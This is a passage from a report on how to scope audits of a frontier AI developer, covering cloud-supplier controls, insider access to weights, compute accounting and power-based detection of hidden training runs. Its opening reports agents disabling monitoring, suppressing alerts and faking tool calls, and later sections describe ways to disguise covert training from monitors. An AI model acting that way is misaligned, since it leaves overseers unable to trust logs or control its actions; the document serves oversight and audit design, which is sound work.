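An agent should not be able to reach the systems that record, grade or stop it. The Associated Press reports that California's complaint cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, though only in small experiments. It found no sign that agents had successfully altered the logs afterwards, but couldn't rule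 it out. If an agent could have edited a log, the auditor should treat that log as weaker evidence and look for a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

The audit should also cover H and the services that its sandboxes use, such as package libraries, graders, network gateways and monitors. The auditor should examine the settings of actual test runs, because restrictions at OpenAI varied between workloads and a standard template might not match any of them. At least one test should have a model try to escape. This could cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent, so Anthropic's advice about a second sandbox and close supervision applies to auditors too.

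When an outside firm tests the developer's models, the audit needs to cover only the environment in which the firm runs them, the credentials it holds, and the logs of what the models did. The audit can leave out the firm's other clients and its office systems if they have no path to that environment. Before testing begins, the developer needs a contract with the firm that gives the auditor the right to examine what the audit covers. If the tester is a government institute, it may refuse such terms. The auditor can then read the agreement and the institute's own evidence, and record the rest as a scope limitation.

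The auditor may also be testing the developer's models. METR, for example, both evaluates models and investigates incidents. An auditor that tests a model in its own environment shouldn't approve that environment itself, so another firm should check it.

A developer could avoid the problem by hosting all outside tests on H, which would leave I with no environment to audit. This would have kept Anthropic's models out of the partner's misconfigured environment. But the developer might then see the outsiders' test questions. When a test depends on keeping its questions secret, it is better to leave I separate and pay someone to inspect it.

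## Can the auditor rely on the cloud provider's own audits?

An auditor can rely on a cloud provider's own audits for some of the provider's controls, but only after reading the full reports and finding out who tested what. At the example developer, those audits are mostly good enough for B (the serving machines, in a cloud region). For A (the rented training cluster), the auditor should ask to inspect the site.

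The developer's auditor usually has no agreement with the cloud provider, so it can't enter the provider's data centre, interview its technicians or read its staff records. But those technicians can open the racks that hold the weights in memory, and the provider's administrators may be able to control the servers remotely. Attackers have also got in through a cloud provider, as in the second Fireworks breach of October 2026.

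Accountants and government buyers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The easiest way to compare their solutions is to follow one control through each.

### A technician leaves

Suppose a technician who works for the owner of A resigns on 6 March 2026. The technician has a badge that opens the data halls and an administrator account on the management controllers, which restart and update servers remotely. The developer has also given the technician a guest account in its sign-on system, F, to run diagnostics on faulty servers. All of this access should end within a day. The developer's auditor is examining the period from January to June.

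The owner knows that the technician has left and can cancel the badge and the controller account. Only the developer can cancel the guest account, and it doesn't know that the technician has left unless somebody tells it.

### SOC 2: leaving the supplier out, or testing it

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. The accountant assesses them against the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, often a year.

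If the company depends on a supplier, its management can choose between two methods of handling the supplier's controls in the audit (AICPA, 2022). Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests controls at both companies and gives an opinion on both (Compass IT Compliance, *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*). The supplier has to give the accountant access, which a large cloud provider has little reason to do for one customer.

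The alternative is the carve-out method, which leaves the supplier's services out of the examination. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* notes that the company must still describe what the supplier does and which types of controls it expects the supplier to have. Expected controls that the company needs in order to meet the criteria are called complementary subservice organisation controls, according to Schneider Downs' *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*. The company may also assume in its report that customers run certain controls themselves.

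The reports of ANS, a British company that manages IT systems for other businesses, show how much can depend on these assumptions. ANS (2023) states that its description doesn't disclose the controls at its supplier. In ANS (2025), which covers August 2024 to July 2025, management confirms that the company's controls were suitably designed "if the subservice organization and user entities applied the complementary controls". A reader needs another report to find out whether the supplier applied them.

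Under the carve-out method, the developer's auditor would find a statement that the owner of A is expected to cancel the access of departing staff. The auditor could check whether the developer had read the owner's SOC 2 report, but wouldn't check the technician's badge. Under the inclusive method, the auditor would pick some names from the owner's list of departed staff and compare each person's last day at work with the date their access ended.

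The AICPA also has a cybersecurity examination, in which management is responsible for every control in its security programme, including those that third parties run, and must address them all in its description. This approach suits a claim about model weights better, because a bribed technician can hand over the weights whether the developer or the cloud provider employs them. But requiring the developer to describe the cloud provider's controls doesn't give the auditor a right to test them.

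### FedRAMP: inheriting the supplier's controls

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services that federal agencies use, has traditionally assessed everything inside an authorisation boundary. Its older guidance uses a federal definition of this boundary that excludes separately authorised systems, even connected ones. Any other outside service that affects the security of federal information belongs inside the boundary, and the agency's approving official decides how closely to assess it.

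A company that builds on an authorised service can inherit controls from it, which means relying on the supplier to run them. FedRAMP's *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, a 2025 draft, gives the example of wiping disks before disposal. A company whose software runs on an authorised platform doesn't have to show how the platform wipes its disks, but it may have to show how it wipes its own engineers' laptops. The company's assessor doesn't repeat the platform's test, but the agency that wants to use the software still has to review both the platform's disk-wiping and the company's.

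The current rules keep the boundary narrow with a different test, as FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) includes whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An earlier version (FedRAMP, 2025) began replacing the old boundary guidance in May 2025. The 2026 rules have applied since 4 July 2026 to new certifications under 20x, the programme's newer path, and will apply from 1 January 2027 to new certifications under the older Rev5 path.

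If we replace federal data with model weights, this test includes A and B because they handle the weights, D and F because they could affect them, and also the owner's data halls. For each third-party resource that meets the test, FedRAMP requires the company to document how and why it uses the resource, how it configures it, and what measures and compensating controls reduce the risk. These requirements don't include testing the supplier's staff.

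*AWS FedRAMP Inheritance*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate, says that on the Rev5 path a company running on Amazon's cloud typically inherits physical protection and only has to document that it does. The developer's assessor would therefore probably treat the technician's badge as inherited and not examine it, provided that the owner of A was authorised. The guest account would remain the developer's responsibility, as would the engineers' laptops.

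Two practices used under FedRAMP would help an AI auditor. FedRAMP's slide template for debriefing agencies instructs assessors to list the inherited controls they excluded from testing. Amazon publishes a matrix showing what its customers must do themselves for each control. A frontier developer and the owner of its cluster could write a similar matrix in a few days, and the row for guest accounts alone would justify the effort.

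### ISA 600: one auditor answers for everything

When a company has many subsidiaries, its financial auditor can't visit all of them. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), the lead auditor divides the group into components and decides which ones need work. A component can be a subsidiary, a branch or a single function, such as an office that processes payments for the whole group. In an AI audit, the staff who run A's data halls could be one component and F another.

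The choice is a matter of judgement, but the standard suggests considering recent acquisitions, major changes, weaknesses found in earlier audits, and how far the components share controls. If the owner of A cancels access through one system at all its sites, the auditor might test that system once. But if the site with the cluster has its own badge system, the auditor should test it separately.

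The standard also requires the lead auditor to set a lower error limit for each component than for the whole group, because small errors can add up. Suppose a developer uses four providers, and each loses 50 technicians a year and has a 99% chance of cancelling each one's access on time. Each provider then has about a 61% chance of making no late cancellations in a year, but the chance that all four make none is only about 13%. An auditor who accepts 99% at each provider may therefore be accepting a combined risk to the weights that would be unacceptable.

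The lead auditor can use another firm's work on a component, including a finished audit, if that firm is independent, competent and willing to cooperate. The lead auditor then evaluates the firm's findings, decides whether to read more of its working papers, and arranges further tests if the work isn't adequate. The published report normally doesn't mention the other firm. If the law requires a mention, the report must state that the lead auditor is still fully responsible.

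This would be the best of the three methods in the technician's case. The lead auditor could ask the owner's auditor whether it had tested any departures at this site in March, read the evidence, and request a larger sample. An auditor who relied on a poor test would also be accountable for it.

However, the method fits a rented cluster less well than a subsidiary. It would suit xAI, since SpaceX owns both the developer and the cluster and can order its staff to cooperate. Anthropic can't give orders to SpaceX's technicians. *AS 2601*, a standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, is a closer fit because it covers companies that buy services from outsiders. It states that a client's controls may include those at its service suppliers, and that when the supplier does nearly everything, the customer may have no practical way to run effective controls of its own. The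 developer is in that position with the badge, but not with the guest account.

Under ISA 600, if the group's own management blocks access so completely that the auditor couldn't give an opinion, the auditor must turn down the work or withdraw where the law allows. If the restriction is outside management's control, the auditor looks for other evidence and considers how the gap affects the opinion. A refusal by the owner of A seems to fall under the second rule, though the auditor could fairly ask why the developer signed a lease without a right to audit.

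### How everyone can pass while the account still works

Suppose both companies have carve-out reports. The owner's report assumes that customers cancel any accounts they have given to the owner's staff, and the developer's report assumes that the owner deals with departing technicians. Both auditors do their work properly and issue favourable reports, but the technician can still log in to F in June.

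The developer's auditor might miss the account even when testing F directly. Trying the credentials of the developer's former employees wouldn't reveal it, because the developer never employed the technician. The auditor would also need the owner's list of former employees.

| Method | Badge and controller account | Guest account in F |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, carve-out | Only the owner's auditor might test them | The developer's auditor might test it, but doesn't have the owner's list of leavers |
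| SOC 2, inclusive | The developer's auditor tests them | The developer's auditor can check it against the owner's list |
| FedRAMP | The owner's assessor tests them; the agency reviews both packages | The developer's assessor has the same trouble as under a carve-out |
| ISA 600 | The lead auditor decides who tests them and reviews the work | The lead auditor can request the owner's list |

Differences in reporting periods can also leave gaps. A 2023 report on the data-centre operator Digital Realty covers January to December, while ANS's reporting year runs from August to July. If the latest report on the owner of A ends on 31 December 2025, no auditor has yet tested what happened when a technician left the following March. The owner could send a letter stating that nothing has changed, but no auditor would have tested that claim.

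The owner of A might also rent its building from an operator like Digital Realty, so the badge system could be covered in a third company's report. Archived PCAOB guidance extends the auditor's analysis to a supplier's supplier. The auditor should follow the chain of suppliers until it reaches somebody who tested the badge system.

The audit firm Schellman suggests asking whether the opinion in a supplier's SOC report was unqualified, whether the auditor found exceptions that affect the customer's service, and whether the customer runs the controls that the report assigns to it. For each control that protects the weights, an AI auditor should also record who runs it, who tested it, at which site, and for which months, with a blank entry meaning that nobody has tested the control.

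### What a developer's certificate can show

Developers can have SOC 2 reports and certificates too, but these may cover less than readers assume. A SOC 2 report covers only the system it names. For example, ANS's covers its "Managed Service Solution System", and Digital Realty's covers its "Data Center Services system". If the example developer's report named only its apps and programming interface, it would cover much of B but might not cover A or C (the weight store) at all.

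This doesn't necessarily mean that the developer is hiding anything. In ANS's report, management measures its controls by whether they achieve the company's service commitments. Customers of an AI developer mostly want their own data kept private and the service kept running. Unless the developer has also promised them that it will protect the weights, its SOC 2 auditor may have little reason to examine how it does so. An accurate report could therefore provide almost no evidence that the weights are protected against theft.

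The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain the developer's SOC 2 Type 2 report and its ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (AI management) certificates, if it has them. Auditors should then confirm that these cover model training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. The guidelines also tell auditors to check that independent audits happen at least once a year and include material changes, such as a new model architecture.

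This is the right check, but the list of environments is incomplete. An auditor should also name the weight store, the control plane and the sign-on system, because a developer could truthfully say its "training environment" is included and mean only the servers. If the certificate doesn't cover one of these systems, the auditor has to examine it directly.

### Who counts as an insider?

In 2025 a critic accused Anthropic of breaking ASL-3, its own security standard, which was meant to protect model weights from most attackers. The critic argued that executives and data-centre staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft could access the machines that process Claude's weights and might have reasons to steal the weights.

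Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections covered all its deployment environments, including cloud providers, without exceptions. It said it couldn't discuss particular partnerships. According to the critic, the company then pointed to a policy update of 14 May, which had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers it promised to stop. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

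The critic objected that most readers would take "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. The critic had therefore expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, but it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the providers with access to the machines. An Anthropic employee answered that the phrase was supposed to mean people with authorised access to the weights. In this employee's view, the company still protected against attackers who were technicians able to touch the machines but without that authorisation. The employee wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way, and the two never agreed on whether Anthropic was meeting its standard.

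They also disagreed about how much a technician could do. A defender of the providers pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps in that claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. Both points are reasonable. The NCC Group review is good evidence about Nitro, but it isn't evidence about a provider with a different design, and the auditor would still have to confirm that the developer's weights are on the machines reviewed.

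The disputed definition of "insider" affects the result of an audit. If the term includes the provider's technicians and the standard doesn't cover threats from insiders, the auditor could find full compliance without asking who can open the server racks. The developer should state which groups its protections are meant to stop, including those at its suppliers, and the auditor should print that list beside the conclusion.

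### Shared reports or direct inspection?

Cloud providers have a good case for offering every customer the same report. If 1,000 tenants each sent two auditors for one week a year, an average of about 38 visitors would be in the data halls at any time. Each would be another person with physical access to the machines, and some might see information about other tenants. FedRAMP's 2025 draft makes the related point that testing low-risk systems can reduce security by taking attention from the ones that matter.

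But a shared report is designed for an average customer, and most customers don't have a single file that a foreign intelligence service would pay millions to copy. Suppose 2,000 technicians leave a provider worldwide in a year, ten of them from the site that holds the weights. An auditor who tests 25 of those departures at random has only about a 12% chance of including anyone from that site. The test may be good evidence about the provider as a whole while providing almost none about that site.

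The provider, which may compete with the developer, also chooses its own auditor, so nobody in the arrangement works for the people who would be harmed if the model weights leaked. The report can still be accurate, since the auditor has professional duties and a reputation to protect.

The two sides can often compromise by asking the provider's auditor to do more. The developer could pay for a separate sample of departures at the relevant sites and have the results sent to its own auditor. This borrows the method of ISA 600 and brings no extra visitors to the sites, but the provider has to agree.

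### The provider's part of A and B

For A, the audit should include the owner's data halls, the staff who can enter them, the administrators who can control the servers, and the management controllers. The auditor should visit, choose names from the owner's list of former staff, and check that those people's badges and accounts no longer work. The developer's work fills almost the whole cluster, so a visit would disturb few other customers. Being a very large customer should also help the developer get an audit clause into its next lease, although an owner with other customers waiting might refuse.

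If the owner refuses, the auditor can use the owner's SOC 2 report if it covers this building and the audit period, and should record a scope limitation for anything the report doesn't cover. Without such a report, the auditor has no independent evidence about the technicians and can't support a claim that only the developer's security team can copy the weights. The audit can leave out the owner's sales office, finance department and other buildings unless someone there can control the cluster.

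For B, the auditor can generally accept the cloud provider's reports on its buildings and staff. A large region has many tenants, so inspecting it directly would be harder to arrange and would expose more people unconnected to the developer. The auditor should still ask for the extra sample of departures from the sites that serve the model, and check that the reports include evidence of the technical separation between tenants. If the provider won't supply either, that is also a scope limitation.

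The auditor needs to test the developer's side of both systems directly, whatever the provider's reports contain. The developer chooses the settings on its rented servers, holds the encryption keys, and decides which of the provider's staff get accounts in F. The developer should require each provider to notify it on the day that anyone with such an account leaves. The auditor can then compare those notices with the accounts that still work.

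## Must customers' workloads be inside the audit?

An audit must cover how much computing customers used, but it usually doesn't have to cover what they used it for. Otherwise, a developer could hide its own training run by labelling it as a customer's job. Usage records let an auditor check for a large hidden run without reading anybody's queries. At the example developer, the audit therefore covers the customer records of B (the serving machines) and the developer's side of J (customers' fine-tuned models, and copies held by customers).

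### Four kinds of customer workload

Most customers send queries to the public service on B. The main risk is that somebody misuses the model, for example in a cyberattack, and the developer's filters and monitors miss it. The developer is technically able to read the queries, though it may delete them quickly or promise some business customers not to keep them.

Which customer data a developer may show an auditor depends on the customer. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer that handles personal data for a business customer must follow that customer's documented instructions unless EU law or a member state's law requires otherwise. An audit required by Illinois doesn't fall under that exception, so the developer normally couldn't show the auditor a European bank's queries unless the bank agreed. Individual users often accept terms that allow safety reviews, but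 the developer still needs a legal basis for sharing their data and must share no more than necessary. US federal law restricts companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents without consent. They can share records of who used a service and how much far more freely, provided the recipient isn't a government body. It isn't settled how far this law applies to AI services.

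Other customers use the fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards even if the customer doesn't intend it to. The developer holds the customer's training data, the resulting weights and a record of the job, but the contract typically lets it use them only to provide the service. An auditor can test the service without access to any of these by signing up as a customer, submitting harmful training data written for the test, and seeing what the service accepts.

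A few customers, such as a government agency with a classified network, may run a copy of the model on their own machines. A thief could steal the weights from those machines, or the customer could remove the filters. The developer knows only what the customer reports, and the customer may report nothing. An auditor can ask to read the contract and the delivery records, but has no right to enter the customer's building.

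Unrelated tenants that share the cloud region with B can stay out of the audit if the cloud provider supplies evidence that they are separated from the model. The developer can't see their workloads, and the provider has usually promised to keep them confidential.

### A training run under a customer's name

Customers' content can reasonably stay private, but if the auditor agrees not to look at customers' jobs at all, the developer can hide anything by calling it a customer's job. An administrator of D (the control plane) could start a training run under the name "Customer 4417", and the auditor would have promised to ignore it. An engineer might also use a customer's label just to get machines sooner, with no plan to deceive the auditor.

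The auditor could then examine every job the developer calls its own and still be unable to verify a claim such as "no unreleased model runs unmonitored". If customer data is off limits, as it may be for METR at Anthropic, the auditor needs another way to show that the jobs attributed to customers are theirs.

### Compute accounting, step by step

Compute accounting is a partial answer. Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips for undeclared training in 2023, and Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers keep the records. These were designs, but most of the tests against developers who try to hide training came in 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared work is what the developer says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work in known or secret data centres. Compute accounting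 is mainly for finding undeclared work in known data centres.

The auditor starts by counting the accelerators, using leases, invoices and site visits. Other companies own A (the training cluster) and B, so their bills are useful evidence that the developer didn't write. The auditor multiplies the number of accelerators by the hours in the month to get the total capacity, then uses D's scheduling records to assign those hours to jobs. Next, the auditor checks the records against a source other than D, such as power or network readings. The hours that nobody can account for are the unexplained remainder.

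*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's computing as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators, then check the total against the accelerator-hours they billed. Providers would report these figures to the US government twice a year, but an auditor could ask for the same figures.

The example developer's accounts for a 30-day month might look like this. The 120,000 accelerators in A and B provide 86.4 million accelerator-hours (120,000 × 720 hours). The division of those hours among jobs is invented.

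| Use | Million accelerator-hours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the frontier model | 58.0 | Training logs and saved checkpoints |
| Research, tests and coding agents | 6.0 | Job records and interviews with staff |
| Recommendation system | 3.6 | Random checks of its jobs |
| Customers' queries | 7.2 | Bills and query counts |
| Customers' fine-tuning | 4.3 | Bills and confirmations from customers |
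| Idle or under repair | 5.6 | Power readings and repair records |
| Unexplained | 1.7 | None |
| Total | 86.4 | Leases, invoices and site visits |

### What 2% could hide

The unexplained hours are 2% of the total, or 1.728 million, which is as much as 2,400 accelerators running all month. Suppose each accelerator can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that. The unexplained hours would then be enough for:

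1.728 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month

That comes to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations a year, or 30% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the Illinois, California and New York laws. This assumes the remainder is 2% every month and all of it went to one training run. It also assumes the hours fell on machines that could work together at the same time, which might not be true of scattered gaps between jobs. At this rate, a hidden run would take more than three years to reach the threshold, or half as long with accelerators twice as fast.

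If the auditor couldn't check the two customer lines, another 11.5 million hours would be in doubt. Together with the remainder, they would be enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year, more than twice the threshold. In practice, the developer couldn't divert all those hours, because customers who got no answers would complain. Even so, keeping customers' jobs from the auditor can matter far more than a few gaps in the records.

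Compute accounting also can't rule out small jobs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on another billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 4,200 accelerator-hours. That is 0.005% of the month's capacity, too little to detect within any realistic remainder. To find out whether the developer secretly fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the access logs of C (the weight store).

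A run can also use more computing than its declared size suggests, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. In an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator claims a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could come from this repetition or from a second run. The auditor could have the developer repeat a short section of training under observation, measure how long it takes, and work out how many hours the whole run should have needed.

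### Can power and network readings check the records?

D's records are the weakest point in the accounts, because a developer that falsifies them can make the remainder as small as it likes. A power meter provides an independent check but sets only a loose limit on hidden work, because the energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format and the numbers it multiplies. A developer could therefore do the declared work with numbers that take less energy and use the saved energy for hidden work, while its total energy use still looked consistent with its records.

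Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tried this on an NVIDIA A100. They hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity from a meter that measured total energy. Their upper limit on what such a meter could miss was 116% of capacity. (The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.)

The limit fell to 5.9% only when the auditor could repeat the declared work, knew how fast the chip was running, and could assume that the hidden work resembled one of two AI workloads that the researchers had measured. No method of independently observing the chip's speed is ready for use. If 5.9% applied to all of A and B, which the researchers don't claim, the hidden work could reach about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. So a power meter can't confirm that the remainder is only 2%. It is more useful for checking machines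 that the developer lists as idle, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a hash of all traffic into and out of a data centre. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and finding different data that produce the same string is practically impossible. If the auditor later asks about a job, the developer has to produce data that match the recorded hashes. The auditor can keep the hashes without learning what customers sent. But checking a customer's job against them would still require the customer's data, either with the customer's consent or on a machine that does the comparison without showing the data to anyone.

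Other proposals rely on the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes hardware that would issue a receipt for each workload. An operator could add up the receipts to show that they account for the whole data centre and that none belongs to a forbidden run. The receipts would be much stronger evidence than D's records if the hardware existed and the auditor could trust it. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get around both built-in and external monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

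### How nuclear inspectors handle the same problem

Nuclear inspectors use similar accounts to look for missing uranium and plutonium. For each part of a plant and each period, they calculate the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and has 104 kg at the end, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the combined error of all the measurements. If the standard error is 0.5 kg, measurement error alone would produce a gap of at least 1 kg about once in every 40 periods, so a single such gap calls for an investigation but doesn't prove theft.

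Large plutonium-processing plants are harder to check than small ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, ten times the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and unannounced visits. Auditing AI developers raises the same problem, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations stays fixed while 2% of a cluster's computing grows with the cluster.

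The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways, probably most seriously because a developer can relabel its computing work. If it records its own training run as customer work, the accounts still balance. A nuclear plant can't hide plutonium by changing the label on the container, because inspectors can weigh and test the contents. Inspectors can also measure plutonium again next month, but once an accelerator-hour has passed, an auditor can only examine the records of it.

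A plant's random measurement errors partly cancel out over a year, while repeated thefts add up. But unexplained computing often comes from missing records, which don't cancel out. A developer with a 2% gap every month may have a hidden run or just a server that never reports its jobs. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to explain where the gap occurs, not only how big it is.

### Recognising training without reading it

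Accounting can't expose a false label, so the auditor needs some way to tell what a customer is running. Researchers have tested ways to do this without seeing the model or data. In training, a chip calculates the model's output, works back through the model to see how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. To answer a query, it only has to calculate the output, so its power and memory use differ from those in training.

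Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine counters built into NVIDIA's chips, such as temperature, power and memory use. They assume nobody has tampered with the counters. That assumption suits B reasonably well if the cloud provider can read the counters below the software that the developer controls. A developer that runs its own machines could report false readings or replay old ones.

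An outside sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and measured the current. The update to the weights was particularly easy to recognise because the current dipped briefly. The four disguises they tested reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. However, somebody has to install the probe and protect it from interference, and the building's owner has to allow it.

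Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but looked for anything that differed from the work the operator had declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre. They looked for the roughly once-a-second pulse that appears when thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results.

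| Study | What it measured | Tested on | Training without a disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own counters | Nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected; at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
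| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day |

These results are encouraging, but the table isn't a ranking. Kimpson didn't test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, which mixes small updates to the model with many ordinary queries. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases came from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The site-wide meter has never been tried in a real data centre, and batteries between the meter and the machines could smooth out the pulse. On the other hand, the strongest disguise in the simulation needed 93% more computing to reach the same result in a small real training test.

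False alarms would be a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of readings from other work for training. If the same rate applied to B's 20,000 accelerators, about 600 of them would look like training at any moment even if none were. Kimpson's monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, B would still produce about 2,300 alarms an hour. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but an auditor would have to concentrate on large groups of machines that keep looking suspicious. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't show that anyone broke the rules.

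Kimpson's method also requires the auditor to record every type of permitted work in advance. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and fail to flag it later. The auditor would have to supervise the recording and then run a known training job to check whether the monitor flags it. This could work for a stable service, but customers often change what they run.

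A more basic difficulty for J is that fine-tuning is training, so an accurate classifier would flag every customer's fine-tuning job without showing whose job it was. That makes the fine-tuning service the best place to hide a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even ordinary queries may become hard to distinguish reliably from training as the two kinds of work become more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

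### Follow the money

For customers' jobs, bills may be better evidence than power readings, because a genuine customer pays and knows what it bought. If a hidden run used 2% of the developer's capacity under a customer's name, that customer should be paying more than $9 million a month at the price per GPU implied by SpaceX's prospectus. Financial auditors routinely write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe, and an AI auditor could ask a customer whether it used 300,000 accelerator-hours in March.

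The auditor should choose which customers to contact by sampling accelerator-hours, not jobs. If a hidden run took 2% of the customers' hours, a random sample of 150 hours would have about a 95% chance of including at least one hour of it. A random sample of 150 jobs would almost certainly miss it, because the run could be one job among millions.

The developer might have a friendly company vouch for a fake job. The auditor should therefore check all large jobs that are run by the developer's affiliates, investors and suppliers, or that nobody paid for, such as free trials and research grants. A developer could also split one training run into many small jobs. To catch this, the auditor can count jobs together if they come from the same customer or start from each other's weights. Splitting a run among several cloud providers is harder to detect, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI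 Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need to share information.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers could reasonably object that usage records are sensitive too. If a law firm's use of the model triples in one week, someone might guess that a big merger is coming. The developer can reduce this risk by replacing customers' names with codes and revealing a name only when the auditor selects that customer for a check. The auditor also doesn't need individual records for the many customers who are too small to hide a large run.

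Readings that seem to contain no content can still expose private information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work by others that used physical signals to recover models' structure and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text from patterns in how some models process it. A probe meant to protect the public from secret training could therefore also be used to spy on customers. Recording less detail would probably reduce this risk, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256. The auditor can also analyse the readings on site, keep only the conclusion, and delete the rest.

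Sometimes the auditor needs to see content, for example to check whether the developer's monitors catch people who plan cyberattacks. The auditor could start by sending its own attacks through a test account. If that isn't enough, it could read a small sample of real conversations on the developer's premises, including some that the monitors flagged and some that they didn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, the auditor should plant a few conversations with known problems and check whether the summaries include those problems.

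Customers' consent can give the auditor access to more records, but the auditor shouldn't rely on volunteers, because customers who misuse the model are unlikely to agree and the developer could easily obtain consent from a fake customer. It would be better to put an audit clause in every new contract for large jobs. Some customers might move to a competitor that doesn't have one, which is a good reason for developers to adopt the clause together or for a law to require it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less intrusive option, in which secure hardware lets a customer prove particular facts about a workload without revealing its code or data.

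The developer has secrets as well. Its accounts would show how much it spends on training and how busy its service is, which competitors would want to know. The auditor can read those figures on the developer's premises and leave them out of the published report.

### What happens to J and the customers' part of B

For B, the audit should include each customer's accelerator-hours, the bills, the filters and the monitors that look for misuse. It should include conversation content only in the samples that the law and the contracts allow. If the developer can't show any real conversations, the auditor can still report on how the monitors handled test attacks, but should record a scope limitation on how they perform with real users. Customers' own apps and computers can stay outside the audit.

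Only part of J belongs in the audit. The fine-tuning service should be included because the developer runs it, fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and the service can be used to hide training. The auditor should examine the service's limits, how large its jobs are and who owns them, and how fine-tuning affects safeguards. The customers' data and finished models can stay out unless a job is large enough to need a closer check or a customer agrees to a test.

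For copies on customers' own machines, the audit should cover the developer's list of copies, the contracts, the protections that travel with each copy, and how the weights leave C. The auditor should compare the list with C's export logs, because an unlisted copy could be anywhere. The audit should not cover the customers' machines. The auditor therefore can't support a claim that nobody has stolen a copy or removed its safeguards, and the developer's own accounts of its computing won't include what those customers train.

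## How should the scope be written, tested and kept current?

Before the work starts, the auditor should write down the scope, the reason for leaving out each excluded system, and the changes that would make the findings unreliable. The developer can propose the scope, but the auditor should decide it. Otherwise, a developer that doesn't want the control plane audited can leave it out, and the report can still be accurate about every system it covers.

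### The parts of a scope statement

This is what a statement might contain at the example developer.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claims tested | No unreleased model runs unmonitored; nobody outside the security team can copy the weights. Definitions attached |
| Protected assets | The frontier model's weights, including checkpoints and compressed versions; the monitors and their logs |
| Systems in | A to J, with the part of each that the auditor tests |
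| Systems out | K and L, with the test behind each exclusion, its date and its result |
| Suppliers relied on | The cloud provider's report on its buildings and staff: who tested what, at which sites, in which months |
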